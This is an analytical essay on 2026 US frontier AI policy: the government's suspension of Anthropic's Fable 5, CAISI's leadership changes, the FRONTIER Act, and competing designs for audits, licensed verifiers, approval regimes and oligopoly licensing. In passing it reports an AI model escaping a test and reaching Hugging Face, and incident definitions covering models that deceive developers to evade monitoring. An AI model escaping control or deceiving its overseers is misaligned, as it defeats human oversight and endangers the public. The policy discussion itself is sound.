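A better standard might not have solved the problem, according to the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) had argued on 8 May that the government cannot certify AI as it certifies drugs. A drug has a fixed chemical makeup, so its risks can be measured, but a model can respond to an almost unlimited range of requests in ways its developer can't predict. Lyons concluded that certification would give false reassurance, and that its cost would burden start-ups more than OpenAI or Anthropic. Lyons preferred to rely on reputation and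 lawsuits, and pointed out that Anthropic had held Mythos back without being ordered to.

The dispute over Fable 5 supports part of this argument. Anthropic says perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible, so officials who insisted on it would never approve a model. But a regulator could apply a narrower test, such as whether a jailbroken model helps attackers more than their existing tools do. Anthropic's restraint with Mythos is weak evidence about what a less cautious developer would do with a similar model.

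### The office that should have written the standard

CAISI was the obvious office to write a public standard, but it spent much of 2026 without stable leadership. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as its director and almost immediately replaced him with Chris Fall. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department changed its mind while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, and PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* attributes the same explanation to The Hill. Officials could reasonably worry about a director's ties to a company that CAISI tests, but they knew about Burns's career when they chose him.

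Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. Commerce told Mills that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become head of CAISI's parent institute only three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. PYMNTS reports that the White House did not name CAISI among the agencies developing Gold Eagle, its new clearinghouse for software flaws.

Ball cites reports that CAISI's staff were under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos and could not talk to other agencies. If so, the stop-work order can't have covered the whole period, because Fall was holding technical meetings in mid-June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), and his office tested Anthropic's safeguards before the end of the month. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments until agencies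 had put the June order into effect, according to an online tracker, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). That would let CAISI keep advising the government but prevent outsiders from checking its work.

### Judging the episode as a regulator

A company that needs government permission can reasonably expect a published standard, a deadline, reasons, a way to appeal and the same treatment as its rivals. The two cases compare as follows:

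| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Published standard | None | None |
| Deadline for a decision | None announced | None announced |
| Reasons | The letter gave no details of the danger | An unnamed source cited "Mythos-like" capability |
| Appeal | Talks with the officials responsible | No order to appeal against |
| Equal treatment | Officials forced a released model offline | Officials delayed a general release |

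The June order's classified benchmark determines which models are powerful enough to need attention, but not what safeguards would make them acceptable, so it could not have filled the first gap. The order's 30-day limit restricts how long the government may have early access to a model, but does not require officials to reach a decision within that time.

Officials gave Anthropic the jailbreak as one reason, but the company said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of it. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as Russia and China without explaining how Fable 5 would help them. Security can justify keeping an attack technique secret, but it is harder to see why officials could not give the company a confidential written account of its own model's fault.

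The export controls were at least a legal act that someone could challenge, and the company Legion Legaltech sued over them on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew them a week later. Anthropic's practical route was to persuade the officials who had imposed them. This was faster than most lawsuits, but it meant that a company's relations with those officials could affect the outcome.

The evidence on whether the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI equally is mixed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, although Anthropic said that model could find the same flaws as Fable 5. In mid-June the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber skills, but ten days later it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. OpenAI was treated more mildly than Anthropic, perhaps because it had shown officials its plans beforehand. But Anthropic says it had done that too, and that the government had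 explicitly approved Fable 5's release.

The case for the government is that it had to act before anyone could settle these questions. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, a law-firm commentary, Loveless described stopping access first and judging the technical merits later as the conservative choice. The need for speed is a good reason to skip a hearing on the first night, when a jailbreak might be spreading, but it doesn't explain why there was still no public standard in August.

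### What the delay cost

Neither company has published how much it lost. According to Ball, developers recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasted four months, 19 days offline would use up about 16% of it and 13 days in limited preview about 11%. The share of revenue lost was probably smaller, because some customers waited and others used the company's older models. The losses would also be smaller if the government delayed rivals at the same time.

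Customers were harmed too. Organisations that were using Mythos 5 to defend their systems lost access to it for two weeks, and more of programmers' harmless requests to Fable 5 are now blocked. Ball feared much larger losses if the restrictions persisted, because companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI to the whole world. The quick approvals made those losses less likely, though investors still can't know how long the next approval will take.

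### Political motive or improvisation

There is some evidence that officials were hostile to Anthropic. Hegseth celebrated the export control as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official said that those who had wanted to give Anthropic another chance now regretted it. Officials also resented the company for publicly dismissing Amazon's report and for enlisting a security expert whom they considered a "radical Democrat". One source suggested that a change of attitude might be the solution, but it would be troubling if a company's ability to sell software depended on its attitude.

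Other facts count against political punishment as the motive. The complaint came from Amazon, which has a large stake in Anthropic's success. Bessent, who received it, had helped repair the company's relations with the White House. Officials were also already concerned about security because they had learned that a foreign telecom company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic's supporters say Anthropic revoked that access without being threatened. The government then restricted OpenAI, which had no comparable feud with it, and released Anthropic's models after the company changed its safeguards. A White House official denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

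The signs of improvisation are stronger. Officials accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" the June order less than two weeks after it was issued, when agencies still had until August to design the procedure it described. Bessent's allies and Cairncross were arguing over who should lead the response, and several White House AI specialists had left or were about to leave. Sources said the government was struggling to keep up with the technology, and Axios called the export control a blunt instrument that officials had used hastily.

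On the present evidence, improvisation is therefore a better explanation than a political motive, although personal resentment may have made officials quicker to act and harder to satisfy. In the Pentagon dispute, a judge could compare officials' internal memos and emails with their public statements. Nobody outside the government has been able to do that in the Fable 5 case, so a political motive remains possible. If officials had published a standard beforehand, outsiders could have checked whether Fable 5 failed it.

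## Choosing the kind of rule and who examines the models

In June 2026 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could look up what officials required before a model could go on sale. A statute could set out the requirements, but Congress would first have to decide which companies it covers, how much it requires, who examines the models and who can stop a release. Those decisions also affect how easily the companies could capture the regulator and how much damage a hostile official could do.

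### Whom the rule covers

Many proposals rely on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Critics objected that falling costs would bring a growing number of ordinary models over that threshold, so legislators limited the bill to models whose training compute also cost at least $100 million.

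Ball and Ramakrishnan knew of no research showing that models above 10²⁶ were especially dangerous. The threshold was a rough way to capture the next generation of models, and it soon looked out of date. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which did better than earlier models partly because it spent longer on each question. This used compute after training, which the threshold didn't count. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold but outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding.

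Even training compute is hard to count. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed training run from a saved copy. It is unclear whether the extra computation counts, and a company near the threshold would prefer whichever answer exempted it. Basing the rule on dangerous capabilities would create a worse incentive, because a company would have a reason not to look for dangers if finding one would subject it to regulation.

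Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate the company as a whole. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. American law often regulates banks and insurers this way because their products change quickly and a careless firm can make a safe product risky.

A company-wide rule can address dangers that no single model creates. For example, a developer might have a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own test, but the two could be dangerous together. The rule could also cover how the company vets its staff and protects valuable training methods from theft. Nobody would need to decide when an updated model counts as new, because the company would report at regular intervals and before any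 major decision.

A developer might try to avoid such a rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law can already treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. They have no good answer to the possibility that dangerous capabilities will spread to many companies well behind the frontier.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines compute with company size. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July. It has three tiers, and each adds to the duties of the one before:

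| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report with each new model it releases; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
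| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the past three years | Hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether its safety measures are good enough |

Rep. Obernolte's office says the bill's link to development spending is meant to spare smaller innovators. The bill counts affiliates together, which resolves the worry about subsidiaries, but its revenue condition leaves a gap. A start-up could raise $12 billion and spend it on a model that it uses only for its own research. With no revenue, it would stay in the lowest tier and need neither a safety framework nor an auditor. It also wouldn't have to publish a report on the model, because that duty begins only when outsiders get access. Yet companies that quietly use AI to build better AI are among those Amodei worries about most.

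The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them, so another gap could open as methods improve. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 4 × 10²⁶ calculations this year, and better methods cut that to a fifth by next year. Another company could then produce the same capability with 0.8 × 10²⁶ calculations and fall outside the bill. Commerce could not bring that company under the bill without a new law.

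The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day, has a different problem, which is its narrow scope. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It covers only systems offered to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not have covered that incident, which began during a test of an unreleased model.

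All these numbers are crude, but an official can't easily manipulate them to exempt a friend or include a critic, which is an advantage for people who distrust the regulator. The classified benchmark in the June executive order may track danger more closely, but outsiders can't check whether officials apply it fairly.

### Disclosure, audit and approval

California's SB 53 is already in force. It requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also requires an outside audit. Amodei wrote in June that Anthropic had helped pass the bill earlier in the year.

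On 2 June OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law based on these three. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined it line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She considered disclosure the easiest part to implement, because companies already publish safety frameworks that Congress could use as templates. Its weakness is that the developer writes the framework, reports on its own compliance and decides what to black out. Khan suggested that companies file a complete copy with a regulator, which could then check what the public version left out. The FRONTIER Act would require this.

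Incident reports depend on how the law defines an incident. Khan points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of "critical safety incident": tampering with or theft of model weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The act doesn't define loss of control. The 72-hour deadline starts only when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, so it would not have produced an early report of Anthropic's April break-in, which the company discovered in July.

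In one kind of audit, a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether the company did what it promised. If a developer's framework promises a single day of testing for biological risks and the company tests for one day, the auditor has to report that it complied, however inadequate the testing was. The annual audits in OpenAI's blueprint and in the FRONTIER Act's middle tier are compliance audits.

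In an assessment of adequacy, the outsider judges whether the safety measures are good enough. This is more useful but requires a standard. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping control.

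Suppose a model would bring $200 billion of benefits but has a 2% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $40 billion, less than the benefits, so the model passes. If the chance is 20%, the expected damage is $400 billion and the model fails. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure the risk of loss of control, so a verifier could honestly arrive at either probability. A developer would press for the lower one, and an official with a grudge could insist on the higher.

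Under an approval regime, a company can't release a model until an official approves it. This is stricter than either kind of audit, which lets the company release the model even if the auditor does nothing. Approval therefore protects the public better against a dangerous model that nobody has had time to examine, but it also lets officials hurt a company just by being slow.

### A government veto on four risks

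Amodei's aviation-style plan separates testing a model from deciding whether it can be released. A developer whose model exceeds a compute threshold must first let a qualified third party test it for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Government officials then use the results to decide whether to block or reverse the release.

The assessor could be a government agency or one of several private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to guard their model weights, let experts try to break into their systems and promptly report incidents involving the four risks.

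Amodei did not propose this earlier because he thought a detailed law in 2023 or 2024 would probably have required pointless work and missed the real dangers. He now thinks the risks are clear enough. His claim is more convincing for cyberattacks, where assessors can watch a model try to break into a test system, than for loss of control or automated research. Assessors do not yet have standards for those two of Amodei's four risks comparable to the engineering standards an aircraft inspector uses to check a wing.

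His design would have made it harder for the government to act against Fable 5 on the evidence officials showed Anthropic at the time. Officials would have needed an outside assessment first, and could not have based a block on the company's attitude. This protection depends on who does the testing, because an agency whose director the president can fire at will might produce whatever assessment the White House wanted. He asks for safeguards against political favouritism but leaves others to design them, set the compute threshold and define "unacceptable".

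### An examiner that the industry pays for

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in July to put the examiner at one remove from both the companies and the government. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it and a federal agency supervises it. TechCentral describes how his version for AI would work:

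1. Frontier developers fund a standards body that has Washington's backing. Independent technical experts hold most of the seats on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and the open-source community.
2. At first, developers voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests them for cyber and biological dangers, and for deception and other risks from agents.
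4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before anyone can offer it in the United States.

The last step would turn voluntary review into an approval regime. It would apply to open and closed models from any country, but not to start-ups or academic projects. Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of 2026 and thought companies would volunteer because being tested would show that they were important.

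Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the plan. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent", though Amodei wants the government to have the power to block from the first day. Agreement among so many rivals is encouraging for anyone who wants the body to exist, but it is less reassuring about the risk of capture, because the same companies would fund the body and sit on its board.

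Industry funding, however, would let the body pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models, and it wouldn't depend on each year's federal budget. An independent majority on the board could stop the companies from dictating decisions if someone else chose those members. The plan had not settled how to do that.

A more basic weakness of the voluntary stage is that no one has to comply. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, said that without compulsion "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard." He pointed out that international bodies for banking and money laundering succeeded because countries faced consequences for ignoring them.

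TechCentral doubts the body could have prevented the Fable 5 shutdown. A published test would have given Anthropic and the government something to refer to, and the body could have managed the repair. But Lutnick would still have had the export-control powers he used, and could have ignored the body's verdict.

### Licensed private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act tries to create a market in examiners. Its top tier covers companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, and each of them would have to hire an "independent verification organisation". The process would work as follows:

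1. A new under secretary at the Commerce Department, whom the commerce secretary appoints, licenses verifiers that have shown a sound testing plan and independence from the AI industry.
2. The developer chooses a licensed verifier and gives it access to the records, staff and systems it needs.
3. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time.
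4. The developer has 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has another seven to say whether that is enough.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government its response and publishes a version with sensitive passages blacked out.

The verifiers would also examine how developers use models internally, which makes this design better suited to the failures of summer 2026 than a test just before release. Because the government gets the report at the same time as the company, an executive can't read the finished copy first and persuade the verifier to soften it.

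A verifier can't block anything. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who can issue an emergency order. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for a company that refuses to hire a verifier, denies it access or fails to file its reports. It sets no fine for rejecting the verifier's advice, though Commerce's regulations might make some corrections compulsory. A developer could therefore publish an unfavorable report and carry on, as long as the danger was not imminent.

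Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that methods would improve faster with competing verifiers than if the law prescribed a single method. It also sees an advantage in the government's power to withdraw licences from verifiers that do poor work. Fathom has an interest in the approach, and Dean Ball was a fellow there when he designed an earlier version of it.

Competition can also make verifiers more lenient. If one verifier usually demands months of extra safety work and another usually demands a week, developers will prefer the second, and the first may lower its standards to stay in business. The bill counters this by making a verifier lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected. A verifier can avoid this penalty by showing that it found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored, so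 it has a reason to record problems in writing.

But a careless verifier has little to fear except losing its licence, because the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless victims can prove wilful misconduct. This gives the official who controls the licences a lot of influence over verifiers. If the under secretary wanted to hurt a particular developer, he might threaten its verifier with a strict review, and the verifier might respond by finding more faults. He would not have to give the developer an order, so the developer would have no order to challenge.

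The newsletter amuse on X raises a shortage of verifiers as a bigger concern. Large companies could keep one on retainer while a newcomer waited months for an appointment. The newsletter acknowledges that small laboratories would not need a verifier, since the duty applies only above $5 billion in revenue. The shortage is therefore a bigger problem for a fast-growing challenger that has just reached the top tier and has 90 days to hire one. The newsletter suggests modest, sensible remedies: publishing waiting times, giving written reasons for an adverse finding, and letting a developer take valid evidence from one verifier to another.

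The bill's prospects are uncertain. As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on the bill beyond referral to two House committees. Trahan published an outline of a revised version on 19 November but had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Unless Congress passes the bill before the new members arrive in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for compulsory safety frameworks but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

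### Government examiners and the problem of the deadline

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants the government to conduct mandatory reviews of the most advanced models before release. He has said that outside audits alone are not enough, according to the X account amuse, which cites reports in the Washington Examiner.

Khan gives a practical argument for government examiners. Only about five companies build frontier models, so officials could examine the models directly. By contrast, the federal government relies on private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many for officials to inspect. Government examiners would not depend on the developer for their pay, and they could use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. Qualified private auditors barely exist yet, so Congress would have to create that industry.

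A government examiner would be independent of the developers but not of the president. CAISI, the obvious candidate, was also short of money and stable leadership in 2026. A law could give it more money and a secure legal basis. Khan estimates that an early draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its 2026 funding, but warns that it would still struggle to match the salaries AI companies pay. CAISI would also have to recruit many of its experts from those companies, so it would need rules on conflicts of interest and on how soon the experts could return to the industry.

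OpenAI's blueprint also relies on CAISI but gives it less power. Once CAISI had the necessary staff and equipment, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes but not forbid the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline for any reason, the developer could release the model without penalty.

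Khan's main criticism is that, with this deadline, the requirement "binds least when capacity is thinnest", since CAISI will miss deadlines mostly because it has too much to do. Suppose CAISI can evaluate one model at a time, each evaluation takes 20 days, and the deadline is 30 days. If three companies submit models on the same day, CAISI will finish the first on day 20, the second on day 40 and the third on day 60. The second and third companies can release their models on day 30, before CAISI has finished evaluating either. Companies that wanted to avoid scrutiny could coordinate to submit their models together.

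Without the deadline, the third company would have to wait 60 days, and an official who disliked it could always put it last in line. Khan suggests funding CAISI to keep up with the expected number of models, or replacing automatic permission with a limited extension. In the example, a single 30-day extension would give CAISI just enough time to examine all three models, and no company would wait longer than 60 days.

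Khan recognises why OpenAI would not want CAISI to block a release. Blocking releases would give one government office the power of a censor, and avoiding that is a reasonable aim in a free society. But publishing a warning doesn't stop a release, and suing afterwards doesn't undo a catastrophe. She therefore finds the arrangement workable for most risks but weakest for those that frontier regulation mainly exists to prevent.

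Khan's other criticism is that developers could have too much influence over the tests. The blueprint has CAISI write them, but asks it to work with the developers and use their measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research. If the companies in effect choose the tests, Congress can pass a neutral law and still end up with rules that suit the industry. Khan wants CAISI to publish its methods, have outsiders check them and keep the final say over the tests. Any of the other examiners would need the same safeguards.

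### Certification in return for legal protection

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a design in which nobody has to take part:

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies with technical expertise and independence from the industry.
2. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards.
3. A developer that wants a certificate chooses a body, which audits it every year.
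4. While the certificate is valid, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models can't sue the developer for damages.
5. The developer loses this protection if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdraws the certificate.
6. The commission audits the private bodies and can revoke their licences for negligence, such as ignoring violations.

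Ball compares AI to the telephone network. If a criminal uses a telephone to defraud people, the victims can't sue the telephone company. He thinks that without similar protection for AI developers, juries would write the first AI safety standards, one unusual case at a time. He also wants several bodies to try different approaches because nobody yet knows which will work.

This design gives an administration less power over developers than the others. A company that distrusts the commission can stay out and keep its present legal position, but the least careful company may also stay out. Suppose certification costs $40 million a year, including the extra safety work. A developer that expects to pay $100 million a year in damages for its customers' misuse will join, but one that expects to pay $20 million won't. If courts rarely hold developers responsible for what customers do, Ball's proposal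 will give developers little incentive to join.

The protection also means that a certified developer no longer pays for harm from misuse unless it has behaved very badly, so the victims may have to. The public benefits only if certification prevents more harm than the fear of lawsuits would have. It may not if developers choose the most lenient certifying body.

Ball's incentive is also weak for companies worried about model escapes, the kind of incident that caused the most alarm in 2026. The protection covers only misuse by others, so it would not help them in court after an escape like the one that reached Hugging Face. Ball wrote that a developer should probably face a lawsuit if its model escaped from a test and began defrauding people.

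### Comparing the designs

| Design | Who pays | Who appoints the examiners | Who can block a model | How companies could capture it | How an administration could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's aviation-style regime | Left open | The government runs or authorises them | The government, for four risks | Supply most of its experts and tests | Declare a critic's model an unacceptable risk |
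| Hassabis's standards body | Frontier developers | A board with an independent majority | Nobody at first; later the body | Use funding and board seats to shape the tests | Press the body to delay or fail a model |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer under examination | Commerce licenses them; the developer chooses one | The commerce secretary, in an emergency | Choose the most lenient verifier | Threaten the licence of a critic's verifier |
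| Gottheimer's government review | Probably taxpayers | The government | The reviewing agency, if Congress lets it | Hire away its experts | Demand repeated reviews of one company |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Taxpayers | The Commerce Department | Nobody | Help write the tests, or let the deadline pass | Make a critic publish a slanted evaluation |
| Ball's certification | Probably developers that opt in | A commission licenses them; the developer chooses one | Nobody | Choose the weakest standard | Threaten a certifier so that a critic loses its protection |

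Using private examiners can make political interference more difficult, because an official who wants a false finding has to persuade or frighten someone outside the government, who may refuse or tell the press. The danger of political abuse remains, since a government that licenses the examiners can put pressure on them. Government examiners, for their part, can still be captured by the companies, because they need the companies' knowledge and often their former staff.

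How a developer gets its examiner may matter as much as whether the examiner is public or private. Khan mentions rotation and independent selection as the usual remedies when a company hires its own auditor. For example, a public lottery could assign each developer a licensed verifier for two years, which would prevent developers from picking lenient verifiers and officials from sending hostile ones. This requires several competent verifiers, and there are hardly any at present.

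The power to block a release is harder to divide safely. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would appoint the official who licenses the verifiers and would also decide whether to issue an emergency order. In 2026 the secretary was Howard Lutnick, who took Fable 5 offline. Amodei's plan to separate the assessor from the decision-maker is better in principle, but only if the decision-maker can't choose or dismiss the assessor. The plans of OpenAI and Ball limit political abuse by letting nobody block a release, but they rely on the developer's judgement in the most dangerous cases.

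All the designs that need new examiners would also take time to set up. If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 July 2027, Commerce would have until late December to write its licensing rules. Very large developers would then have a year from the first usable licence to hire a verifier, so a company could wait until December 2028 even if Commerce issued that licence as soon as the rules were ready. Reports on new models could start much sooner because they need no licensed examiner, and the duty to report incidents could begin within six months.

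## Licensing only a few developers

The designs compared so far admit any company that can meet the requirements. Oligopoly licensing would license only a few frontier developers and forbid everyone else to work at the frontier. A trustworthy regulator could then watch the whole frontier closely, but an untrustworthy one would need to win over or frighten only a handful of companies.

Nobody seems to have published a proposal for the whole scheme. People have proposed its parts separately, mostly for other purposes: licences for frontier developers, utility-style regulation of a concentrated industry, and legal permission for competitors to slow down together.

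### Where the parts come from

Licensing is the oldest part of this proposal. In 2023 Sam Altman told the Senate that OpenAI supported licensing requirements of the kind "common in safety-critical and other high-risk contexts", according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of approval regimes for frontier AI. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, also told senators that "we need a licensing regime". Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* describes a joint proposal by Altman and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that included safety standards and a new federal agency to enforce them. The plan, as Brookings describes it, did not limit the number of licences.

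Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley drew up a framework that made a licence conditional on risk management, testing before release and incident reporting. Hawley said he did not want "some hugely onerous regime that only the major corporate players can comply with", according to Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023). Although he was a leading supporter of licensing, he thought AI was already likely to transfer power to the biggest corporations, and licensing only a few developers would deliberately concentrate power in this way.

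The idea of AI as a utility is more about economic power than catastrophes. Sitaraman (2026) explains in *AI as a Public Utility* that American law has long had special rules for businesses such as railways, electricity companies and banks. Other businesses depend on these services, and competition often works badly because one or a few firms can serve everyone efficiently or because customers can't easily switch. The rules typically aim to keep the service reliable, prevent excessive prices and stop a company from favouring some customers over others in the same position. Altman has said he sees a future in which intelligence is "a utility like electricity or water".

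Most recently, AI leaders have asked for shared limits on AI development. On 30 November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed a common limit on how far AI may surpass humans, with each developer proving its safeguards before crossing the next threshold, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. The same day, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggested a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Both proposals could be made conditions of a licence, but neither requires limiting the number of companies.

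### How the scheme would work

Put together, the parts might work like this:

1. Congress defines frontier work, for example by an amount of training compute, and fixes the number of licences at three.
2. An agency chooses the holders from companies that meet its safety and security requirements.
3. Each licence sets conditions on testing, the protection of model weights and the pace of development.
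4. Inspectors work inside the companies and watch training as well as releases.
5. If a company breaks its conditions, the agency can fine it, suspend its training or withdraw its licence.
6. Anyone who runs a large data centre must refuse to train a frontier model for a company without a licence.

ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes separate licences for several of these steps. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and applicants would have to submit detailed plans for managing risks, including procedures for shutting a model down. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) also gives reasons for licensing development as well as release. But it describes licensing as excessive for the systems of 2023 and proposes reserving it for activities that could cause large-scale harm when other rules look inadequate.

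The last step makes the ban on other developers enforceable. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes a regime in which the government tracks and licenses the hardware for frontier AI as well as the models. Hardware is a tempting place to check because large training runs need so much of it. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations takes about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. It would be difficult to hide that many chips and their electricity supply from a government that was looking for them.

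Choosing the licence holders is harder. If the agency picks the companies with the most capable models, every developer has a reason to race until the decision. The agency could avoid this by judging capability at a past date, but that would reward companies that had already raced. Although the richest bidder might not be the safest, an auction would leave officials less room for favouritism, because a court could check who bid the most more easily than who was the most responsible.

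### Why someone might want only a few

A small number of companies is easier to inspect. If a thorough inspection takes 40 specialists per company, three companies require 120 and twelve require 480. The government already struggles to hire such specialists, so if it had to inspect twelve companies, it might inspect none of them well.

Limiting the number of developers could also reduce racing. In the earlier race example, A and B could not keep a promise to slow down because a third company, C, had never made one. Under oligopoly licensing, C would have to stop its frontier work, and the agency could impose the same speed limit on A and B. But American licensing would not stop a Chinese developer. The agency could also apply a speed limit to C without ending its frontier work, so slowing the race is a weaker reason to limit the number of companies than the shortage of inspectors.

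Having few developers also creates a safety risk. Each company chooses its own methods for training and controlling models, and nobody yet knows which methods will work. If all three licensed companies rely on the same mistaken idea, there may be no other company to discover the mistake.

The remaining argument is that a scarce licence gives its holder something valuable to lose.

### What a licence is worth

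Suppose, for illustration, that a licence lets a company earn a profit of 10 a year, and that the company discounts future profits at 10% a year, so that 110 next year is worth 100 today. A profit of 10 a year forever is then worth 10 / 0.10, or 100, today.

Now suppose the company can gain 20 by secretly skipping safety tests, but doing so adds a 30% chance that it will lose its licence. The expected loss is 30% of 100, or 30, which is more than the gain, so the company does the tests.

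If many companies had licences, competition might reduce each one's profit to 2 a year. A licence would then be worth only 20, and a 30% chance of losing it would be an expected loss of 6. The threat would deter only shortcuts worth less than 6, so the company would skip the tests.

In general, let π be the annual profit, *r* the discount rate, *p* the added chance of losing the licence and *g* the gain from a shortcut. The threat works when *p* × π / *r* is greater than *g*. The result depends as much on the company's patience and on the regulator's resolve as on its profit:

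| Annual profit | Discount rate | Added chance of losing the licence | Expected loss | Deters a shortcut worth 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 30 | Yes |
| 2 | 10% | 30% | 6 | No |
| 10 | 50% | 30% | 6 | No |
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 5 | No |

The third row could describe a company that expects the race to end within a few years. It cares little about profits after that, so even a very profitable licence does little to restrain it. This is a serious weakness, because a company that believes it is about to build superintelligence is the one a regulator most needs to restrain.

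The situation in the fourth row could result from the scarcity of licences. If only three companies may sell frontier AI, closing one of them could disrupt hospitals, banks and the armed forces. The company would know that the regulator would hesitate to do so. The regulator could make its threat more believable by suspending new training while letting the company sell its existing models, or by keeping another qualified company ready to take over. Suspending training would cost the company less than closure, so it would also deter less.

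Customers would pay for the deterrence, since the extra profit comes from higher prices. Auctioning the licences could return some of that money to the public. A company that pays 90 for a licence worth 100 still loses 100 if the agency later withdraws it, because it can't get the 90 back. The government could also create a large potential loss by requiring a deposit that a company forfeits if it breaks the rules. A company with a licence worth 20 and a deposit of 80 also has 100 to lose, and the government can license as many companies as it likes on these terms. But a start-up might not be able to raise the deposit, so this rule could also favour the richest companies.

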